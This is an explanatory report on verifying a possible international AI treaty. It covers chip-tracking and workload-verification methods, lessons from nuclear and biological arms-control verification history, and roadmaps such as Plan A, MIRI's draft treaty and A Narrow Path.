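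Scher and Thiergart compare low-tech and high-tech ways to check where a country's chips are. In the low-tech version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. States could begin this immediately. In the high-tech version, each chip would report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server by cable. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to impersonate the chip, so this approach probably needs better protection than current chips have.

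Both versions recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than hoping to find secret data centres later. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors have a manageable place to start. The approach works less well for chips that customers bought before tracking began, because the first count relies partly on their owners' reports.

To check that a model has passed its tests, Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing, so that the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test questions. The same technology could confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use. They expected minimal versions soon, although current chips may not withstand attack by a state. They also consider the science of evaluation immature, so a verifier might prove that a model passed a test that doesn't measure the danger.

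The choice of rule can make verification easier. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) describes growing interest in inference-only verification, which checks only that chips are running permitted, finished models. This would suit a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against relying on inference-only verification alone. If the tools can support only a total pause, governments that would accept slower training but not a halt may have no agreement they are willing to sign.

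An agreement could also limit how companies divide their compute between activities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its work in a database and publish the totals. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent. They argue that the basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

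If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 20 per cent might really be using 26 per cent, still far below 66. The method might therefore be good enough to verify a general slowdown. It would be much less useful for ruling out one forbidden project, because at a company with a million chips, 6 per cent is 60,000, far more than the few thousand that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

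### How long would the missing tools take?

Published estimates range from a few months to five years, largely because they cover different stages of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for adding a secure processor to existing chips, and Harack and colleagues estimate five years for verifying data-centre rules at scale.

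Engineers could demonstrate a verification system within months, but a working treaty system might still take years because adversarial testing and manufacturing come after the demonstration. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can build from existing parts and install within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent. No pilot has shown that these design targets are achievable.

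The five-year estimate also counts years of serious effort, so the tools will not necessarily arrive in 2030. Interest has grown. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on verifying AI systems in May 2026. But attending a workshop is a much smaller commitment than spending several years building a tap.

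If states paused training before the verification tools were ready, they would probably have to switch data centres off. A switched-off data centre is fairly easy to check, but it can't serve hospitals or businesses. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. Having those tools would therefore greatly reduce what states must give up under an agreement.

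The table sorts the main claims by how ready the methods for checking them are. "Usable now" means that states could start using a method without inventing anything, though it might not catch a determined cheat.

| Claim | Usable now | Prototype | Research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are where the prover says | Inspectors counting chips; cameras | – | Location reports that a state could not forge |
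| Declared chips run only finished models | Inspectors with access to code and logs | Current sensing; taps and recomputation on one rack | Taps and sensors across a whole data centre, secure against a state |
| A particular model produced a particular answer | Rerunning the model with full access to it | Recomputation; FlashProve | Confidential checks that two rival states both trust |
| Training followed the agreed code and data | Inspectors with access to code and logs | – | Confidential recomputation of large training runs |
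| A model passed the agreed tests | Evaluators with direct access to the model | Tests using confidential computing | Tests that reliably reveal dangerous abilities |
| No large undeclared compute exists | Satellites, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | – | A complete record of chips from factory to data centre |

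## Did arms control build its verification tools before or after its treaties?

For nearly as long as nuclear weapons have existed, governments have disagreed about whether the verification tools or the treaty should come first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how the United States insisted from 1946 on a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. American officials feared that a society as closed as the Soviet Union could test weapons in secret. Soviet officials said that inspections without a treaty would only help American spies.

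Over the next fifty years, these two governments and others took four approaches to verification. They limited one treaty to what they could already check, and signed another before settling how to measure compliance. For two more treaties, they prepared the tools years before negotiators needed them. They also signed one treaty with no means of checking compliance.

### A test ban without the difficult part

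A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. A deep underground test may be detectable from a distance only by its seismic waves, and thousands of small earthquakes produce similar waves every year.

In July 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study whether they could detect violations of a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had first rejected the meeting, saying that a ban was a political matter. US President Dwight Eisenhower called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets took this to mean that the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

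The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Even so, they agreed within eight weeks on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of seismic events at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving the rest for possible inspection.

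The technical consensus lasted less than five months. In January 1959, US negotiators announced that new tests in Nevada suggested detection was harder than previously thought, and that the network would reliably detect only explosions above about 20 kilotons. American physicists also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker.

When the scientists met again in November 1959, they split along national lines. Barth gives the formulas that each side fitted to the American explosions. For a test of *Y* kilotons, the seismic magnitude *M* was:

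- American version: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet version: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

A 1-kiloton test would have a magnitude of 3.65 on the American formula and 4.2 on the Soviet one. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. Part of the disagreement was over which measurements to leave out. Each side made technical arguments that supported its own government's position.

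Early estimates of how well seismologists could tell earthquakes from explosions proved far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s, seismologists put the number at about zero.

The US government responded to the uncertainty by paying for research. In March 1959 its Panel on Seismic Improvement urged the government to set up sample detection networks without delay. It also called for new instruments in the world's existing seismic stations within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone. The panel proposed spending about $18 million a year to improve seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government provided roughly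 what the panel asked for, mainly through Project Vela, which the Defense Department's research agency began in 1959.

Under Vela, the United States installed standard seismographs at about 125 stations, most of them abroad. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the Americans presented the network to host countries as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. The government had reason to fund the network even without a treaty, because it wanted to know about Soviet underground tests either way.

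The research led the US government to ask for fewer inspections. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. In 1961 the US had wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 it was asking for eight to ten, and by early 1963, in Daley's account, for seven. The Soviet offer stayed at two or three. Soviet negotiators had always said the number was a political choice, so better seismology gave them no reason to change their offer.

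The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made both governments more willing to compromise, but they still could not agree on inspections. In July 1963, after ten days of negotiations in Moscow, they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no verification provisions. Each side assumed that its own national technical means would be enough for the kinds of test it banned.

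The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the public's main complaint, but did much less to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Reliable tools for monitoring underground tests arrived a few years later. Seismologists found that when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker waves along the surface. Some of the first good evidence for this appeared in 1963. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales conclude, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963. This was about five years too late for the political opening that followed the missile crisis.

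An earlier start might not have closed the whole gap. Seismologists learned most from recording real underground explosions, and very few took place before 1961. People building tools for an AI treaty have an advantage because they can create violations to test their tools on. Kimpson, for example, ran the forbidden training to see whether his current sensor would detect it.

Better instruments might still not have led to a complete ban in 1963. Richards and Zavales think Congress would probably not have supported one even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections.

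Waiting for better data also had a drawback that nobody could see at the time, because a treaty based on the poor science of 1960 would have restricted Soviet testing far more than the Americans believed. Early that year, both sides were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, although they disagreed about inspections and about whether to suspend smaller tests. American experts thought this limit corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but it later turned out to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site.

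### Signing first and arguing about the instruments later

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They had hoped to agree on long-range missiles, and when they could not, they wanted their summit to produce some other agreement.

The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. Van der Vink and Paine report in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The American side then raised its offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits.

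When the leaders signed, American estimates of the size of Soviet tests were accurate to within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton explosion, 95 per cent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this adequate. They expected to detect repeated tests above the limit, and thought that one mismeasured test would give the Soviets much less military advantage than the limit denied them. In the 1980s, the instruments were no worse, but the Reagan administration was less willing to accept the uncertainty. Its officials used the same factor of two to argue that the treaty was not verifiable, telling Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that the Soviets could not have counted on such an error, because the Americans had only about a one-in-40 chance of measuring a 300-kiloton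 test at 150 or less.

Much of the error was avoidable. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, so a bomb exploded there looks smaller from a distance than the same bomb exploded in Kazakhstan. When American scientists applied their formula for Nevada to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they estimated its size at 300 kilotons. To correct for this difference at Soviet sites, they needed measurements of a few Soviet explosions whose true size they knew.

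The treaty provided for an exchange of this information, but only after ratification. Some US senators would not ratify it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The ordering problem was therefore built into the treaty. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

In the meantime, the US Air Force corrected its estimates by only about half as much as the seismic evidence suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. This made legal tests close to the limit look illegal. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although several technical reviews found no basis for the charge.

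Scientists could also have reduced the random part of the error by combining different types of seismic wave. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is

*K*^(1/√*n*).

With *K* = 2, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The third type of wave was hard to measure from outside the Soviet Union, so the full improvement depended on stations inside the country.

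President Reagan wanted a different technique, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

Specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to compare their methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada in August 1988, and the Soviet Union did the same at Semipalatinsk in September. Scientists from each country took measurements at the other's site. The experiment was meant to help the two governments agree on effective verification measures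 for the treaty, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

The first result was embarrassing for the Americans because CORRTEX, their preferred method, put their own explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists, using the distant measurements that the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, put it at 140 kilotons. The difference was well within CORRTEX's expected error, but an American official applying the usual standard of suspicion would have had to accuse the United States of a violation.

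The treaty entered into force in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the joint experiment with enabling the two sides to agree on verification procedures, and so to ratify. Van der Vink and Paine accept that the experience set useful precedents, but they think most of the dispute was a pretext. CORRTEX is useless for detecting secret tests, because someone has to drill a hole next to the bomb beforehand. In their view, opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX for that reason, to use up time that might have gone into negotiating a ban.

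Van der Vink and Paine wanted a complete ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that campaigned on nuclear testing. But there is more than guesses about motives to support their case. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that people in the US government who wanted to slow progress towards a test ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. In 1987 the White House criticised seismologists for having no data from the Soviet Union, yet it rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 seismic stations there, which the Soviets had shown every sign of accepting. The NRDC had already set up three temporary stations around the main Soviet test site in 1986, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

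The late ratification probably did little to weaken the limit, since both governments said they were observing it from 1976. The greater harm was a decade of accusations, which made a stricter treaty harder to pursue. In the 14 years between the limit's start date and ratification, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

### Practising on earthquakes

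While the two governments argued about the threshold, seismologists from both countries were working together on a system to verify a complete ban. The idea for this collaboration came from two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that the work needed a permanent group with a political mandate. The standing disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976.

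Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, describes the work from the inside, having been the group's Italian member. Governments asked the experts to specify a global network of seismic stations, the communications between them, and the centres that would analyse the data. The group then ran three large trials:

- In 1984, stations sent brief measurements of each seismic signal, mostly over a telecommunications network that weather services used.
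- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings over faster links, and up to four experimental centres, including one in Moscow and one near Washington, analysed the results.
- From 1995 to 2000, more than 50 countries took part in running a prototype of a single international data centre.

The countries participating in the Group of Scientific Experts supplied the stations, staff and money. The group worked by consensus, so every report needed the approval of both the American and Soviet experts. In 1959, their predecessors had argued over a handful of American bomb tests on which a treaty might depend. The group instead worked mainly with recordings of natural earthquakes, which contained no military secrets. It also had years to settle technical disagreements, and no treaty depended on the outcome.

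The end of the Cold War brought the political change that the experts could not. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The experts' final trial was under way by then, and staff later transferred its software to the permanent data centre in Vienna.

Even for this treaty, only some of the tools came before the agreement. The treaty relies on four monitoring technologies, which detect seismic waves, radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote shortly before the treaty opened for signature that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four, largely because of the group's work. States had a thoroughly tested design for the seismic network before signing, and built most of the complete system afterwards.

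Preparing the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty was supposed to take three years, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. By June 2025, nearly 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, its organisation, the CTBTO (2025), had installed 301 of the 321 planned monitoring stations. In October 2026 it certified an infrasound station in Antarctica, which was the last one the United States had promised to provide, as the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports.

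The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the United States has still not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty can't enter into force until all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine have not. Until then, no member can demand an on-site inspection, although the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, continues to rehearse them. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* describes plans for a full-scale exercise to follow a preparatory one in Hungary.

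Two decades of technical work therefore produced a functioning monitoring system but not a treaty in force. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only states known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them has signed it. It is hard to say how much of other states' restraint is due to the network, because several nuclear powers had stopped testing before it existed.

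Early preparation was more successful for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch. Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, found that researchers had developed the verification methods before negotiators raised the subject. The methods had no effect for some time, but were available when the politics changed.

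Toivanen wrote the study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory that benefits when governments pay for technical preparation. The sequence of events is still informative, and it fits the experience of the Group of Scientific Experts, whose work also had little diplomatic effect until a political shift that the group did nothing to bring about. We can't tell from either case whether the negotiators would have managed without the preparation, perhaps by accepting cruder checks.

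The INF inspections were also temporary. *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that they ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, the parties no longer had the legal right to use the inspection tools that had worked at the start. They had no agreed procedure for demanding an inspection and could rely only on their own satellites and other national technical means. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

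### A treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides no system for checking whether they comply. Signing was relatively easy for the United States, which had already renounced such weapons on its own. The Soviet Union also signed but ran a large secret biological weapons programme, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

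The convention's members did not ask for a technical study of verification until 1991. A group of government experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and listed 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring with instruments. The experts considered how well each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They concluded that some measures would strengthen the convention.

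Diplomats then spent 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 negotiating a verification protocol. Their chairman circulated a 210-page draft in March 2001. In July the US government rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and business. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no standing verification system.

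Biology partly explains the failure. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets. AI chips present a similar difficulty because they can either serve a chatbot or train a forbidden model. But Daley also attributes the failure to ordinary political disputes over business confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

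Practical experience may also have mattered. The seismologists operated their methods for two decades, whereas the VEREX experts listed and assessed methods over two years. A government that disliked the biological protocol could say that its measures would not work, and the protocol's supporters had no large international trials to cite in response.

The convention counts against the idea that signing a treaty creates demand for verification tools. It provided a legal purpose for such tools and a permanent group of members with an interest in compliance, but those members took nearly twenty years to commission even a study of verification. States already had the ban and no longer had to settle verification to get it.

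### What each order cost

| Order | Treaty | Means of checking at signature | Who paid for the tools | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty narrowed to what states could check | Limited Test Ban, 1963 | National technical means, adequate for the tests it banned | Mainly the US defence budget | More than 1,500 underground tests in three decades |
| Signature first, tools later | Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Seismic estimates accurate to a factor of two | Both governments; the NRDC set up some stations | 16 years until entry into force; a decade of accusations |
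| Tools first | INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspection methods that researchers had prepared | Governments | Research that had no effect for years |
| Tools first, with most of the network later | Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | A tested seismic system; three less developed technologies | Participating countries, then the signatories | Two decades of trials, then upkeep for a treaty not in force |
| No tools | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None designed for the treaty | Nobody until the 1990s | A large Soviet programme; still no verification system |

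Governments signed the threshold treaty with disputed tools and the biological convention with none, so tools do not always have to come first. The case for building them first is stronger for treaties that require intrusive checks. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to inspect them. The two treaties that provided for extensive inspections, in 1987 and 1996, followed years of preparation.

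In all of these cases, states signed without first completing a large new verification system. For the comprehensive test ban, they showed that a method worked, agreed on the treaty, and then built most of the verification network.

Demonstrating a method is usually much cheaper than deploying it. The 1959 panel's research programme would have cost $18 million a year. A 1960 Defense Department study estimated that just 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. Officials soon withdrew that estimate as inflated because it included large airfields and the hire of icebreakers, but even a tenth of the lower figure would have paid for more than five years of the research. By analogy, two governments considering an AI treaty would need convincing trials of network taps before they signed, but could install most of the taps afterwards.

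### How far does this history apply to AI?

Five treaties are a small sample, and they are not independent. Three concern nuclear testing and relied on the same branch of science. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated most of the negotiations, and the end of the Cold War helped conclude several of them. The pattern might be different for another rivalry, or for a technology that produces no signal comparable to a seismic wave.

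Verification research that never contributed to a treaty is also easy to miss. If governments had funded twenty research programmes and only two had contributed to a treaty, historians would write mostly about those two, and early preparation would look like a reliable route to agreement even though it had failed nine times out of ten. Much of the surviving history also comes from people who did the work, such as Console, or from institutions that want more of it done. Similarly, nobody can count the agreements that leaders never proposed because they assumed verification was impossible.

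Political interest may explain both the tools and the treaties. The US government paid for Vela because it was already negotiating a test ban and wanted to watch Soviet tests. If it had cared about neither, there would probably have been no seismograph network and no treaty, but the lack of seismographs would not have been what prevented the treaty.

Daley notes that the seismologists also had an established system of arms control to work within. Their Group of Scientific Experts reported to a permanent conference in Geneva, where diplomats could take up its results when their governments were ready. AI verification researchers have no comparable body to receive their findings.

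The largest difference is time. The Group of Scientific Experts began work 20 years before the comprehensive treaty opened for signature, and governments may want an AI treaty much sooner. Seismologists' measurements also stayed useful, because a 5-kiloton explosion in a given kind of rock shook the ground in 1996 just as it had in 1958. In AI, better algorithms can increase what a developer achieves with the same chips within months, so a limit on compute that made sense when negotiations began might be too loose by the time anyone signed.

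AI researchers would avoid some of the seismologists' delays. The seismologists spent years waiting for explosions and earthquakes, sent early results by telex, and had to prepare for a single joint experiment at two remote test sites. An AI researcher can run hundreds of workloads in a week, simulating both compliance and cheating, and share the results the same day. This could make the technical trials much shorter, but it would not shorten disputes like the one over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

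## Where do roadmaps for an AI treaty place verification?

The nuclear powers that accepted intrusive inspections had first seen the methods work, but they installed most of the equipment after signing. Anyone planning an AI treaty must similarly decide which checks have to work at signing and which can come later.

Three roadmaps differ in what governments would need to check before signing, what gets built afterwards, how long that takes, and what happens if the verification tools are late. Most of these differences come from the rule each plan would impose.

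### Plan A: sign a crude deal, then refine it

The most detailed roadmap is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US research group. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China might hold back superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) until 2040. The six authors call this course Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business writer's guide to the scenario and its supplements, reports that they estimate the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 per cent.

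Little verification comes before the deal. In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law that doesn't fundamentally change the situation, and in 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the US election. In 2029 the American president proposes international cooperation and China accepts. Hamamoto describes what the two governments do in the first year:

1. Owners of major data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publish their large purchases and sales. The first to declare are companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about $100 million of chips. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.)
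2. Analysts from many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.
3. All new training runs stop, but companies can keep running finished models.
4. Each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm no new training is taking place.
5. Other countries join, and by the end of the year most of the world belongs.

AI research restarts in 2030 under a stricter system. Companies then make their models more capable until 2035, when AI matches the top human experts and the companies pause again.

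The rule therefore starts out broad and becomes more precise. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first stage as "a crude stopgap deal in a rush", from which governments build up to a mature system. Lui notes that the plan explicitly puts tools for checking that chips run only finished models ahead of tools for checking training.

One of the early tools resembles the throttled connections that Scher and Thiergart describe. The plan's verification supplement proposes removing the fast network between racks of chips. If the remaining connection were capped at 10 megabytes a second for each rack, sending a one-terabyte training update (a trillion parameters at one byte each) would take about 28 hours. Training methods that send smaller or less frequent updates could partly avoid this limit, so the supplement adds network taps, recomputation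 and memory wipes.

Checking permitted training is harder, and Plan A leaves only about a year between the deal and the restart of research. The AI Futures Project would avoid part of the problem by making almost all AI research public. A Chinese inspector who read the code for an American training run would then learn little that wasn't already public. Verification tools would still have to protect customers' conversations, because the use of finished models would stay private, but they would no longer have to hide most algorithms. But the leading companies would lose their research secrets to everyone at the start, instead of risking a leak to inspectors.

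### How long does Plan A allow for the tools?

Accounts of Plan A often say its monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. The figure comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not listed as an author. In the scenario, engineers are already fitting devices to data centres in 2029, the year of the deal.

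Both can be true only if much of the development happens before signature. For a deal on 1 July 2029, a two-year programme would have to start by July 2027. The plan's authors seem to agree. In *Additional research for Plan A*, published a day after the scenario, one of them lists the capacity to retrofit data centres among the things people should already be building. Alexander has also recommended grants to organisations working on the technology. Under Plan A, signature therefore comes before the verification system exists but after most of the engineering is done.

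The 2029 date also depends on how fast AI advances. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, an author explains that the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and that starting well after that point would make secret projects much more worrying. If automated coding arrived in 2028 instead of 2030, the equivalent deal would have to begin in 2027, and a two-year programme should have started in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, expects AI to advance somewhat faster than in the scenario.

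Companies in Plan A keep serving customers from the first day. If the devices were late, then until the retrofits were finished, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was training a new model on the same chips. Governments that found this too risky would have to switch the data centres off, which David (in Somerville) thinks a training pause would probably require today. If the tools for checking training were the only ones late, companies could keep running finished models and the training pause could last longer. A longer pause would fit the plan's first principle, which is to slow down whenever high confidence in safety requires it.

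Money is a smaller obstacle than time. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. In the scenario, about 2,800 H100-equivalents, worth $18 million, make up 0.001 per cent of world compute, which implies a world total of 280 million, worth roughly $2 trillion. Even at $9 billion, the hardware would cost about half of one per cent of the value of the chips.

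### How many chips could stay hidden?

The other widely repeated number, that Plan A would track 98.5 per cent of existing chips, also comes from Astral Codex Ten. In the main scenario, the hidden share is slightly lower, with each side confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute.

In Hamamoto's account, investigators cannot trace about 1 per cent of chip sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had scrapped the chips. Half of these chips later turn up in data centres that analysts find on satellite images. To find the remaining 0.5 per cent, the two governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

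The supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States also carries out its part competently. The range is an 80 per cent interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Alexander's 98.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

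He also writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips were in monitored sites, but the supplement's percentages refer to the world's compute. If China owned 15 per cent of the world's compute and hid 1.4 per cent of the world's total, it would be hiding more than 9 per cent of its own.

On the scenario's figures, even half of one per cent comes to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the few thousand chips that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale. Plan A therefore would not rule out a secret frontier project. Its safety depends on such a project being slow, and Alexander reports the authors' estimate that it would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

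A secret project would fall behind because everyone else would keep adding compute. In the scenario, world compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. If the hidden stock stayed at 1.4 million, its share would drop from 0.5 per cent to about 0.002 per cent. But better algorithms can leak to a secret site, where they would let the hidden chips do more. The AI Futures Project therefore wants AI to improve mainly through larger data centres, with algorithmic progress held back.

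Alexander thinks governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two, because a hidden project might catch up, training might come to need so little compute that a few scattered machines could do it, or the deal might collapse. He points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments sign first and then spend five years building the verification tools, they could use up much of the time the agreement was meant to gain.

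### MIRI's draft treaty: a halt that needs no new technology

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a blunter rule that governments could start checking sooner. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would stop the development of more dangerous AI but keep using existing systems.

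The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, far less than frontier models need. It also requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, where inspectors can count the chips and watch what happens to them. Once most chips are in known places, a large cluster anywhere else is suspicious whatever it is used for.

The two numbers fit together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. Sixteen of them would then do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need

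10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. The owner of a single small cluster could therefore do little harm with it, and inspectors don't have to visit every university laboratory. Someone could still link many small clusters together, so the inspectors would also have to look for coordinated use.

MIRI believes the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. Before signing, states would need willing partners and trained inspectors, but not a new kind of chip or a perfected network tap. Better devices could later reduce the need for intrusive inspections. If those devices were never developed, the halt could still continue, though it would remain inconvenient.

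MIRI concedes in the introduction to its draft that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. The risk of leaks comes from relying on inspectors instead of waiting for tools that reveal less.

The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Of the draft's rules, this is the hardest to check by counting chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper. MIRI's simple verification methods are ready for the rule on large training runs but much less ready for this one. For research, MIRI proposes legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, and it acknowledges that new AI methods could make the agreement less effective.

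A halt also makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at the same 40 per cent utilisation, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. In Plan A, the monitored companies would keep improving their models and would probably stay ahead of a secret project. Under a halt they would stop, and the secret project could overtake them. MIRI's rule is easier to check at a declared data centre, but it gives governments less protection if they miss an undeclared one.

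### *A Narrow Path*: national bans first

*A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, has three phases. In the first, countries pass national laws that ban superintelligence and some of the abilities that could lead to it, such as improving other AI. They also license the development of powerful systems. The aim is to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase sets up international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undermining these limits. Countries would wait until the third phase to work towards powerful AI that people can control.

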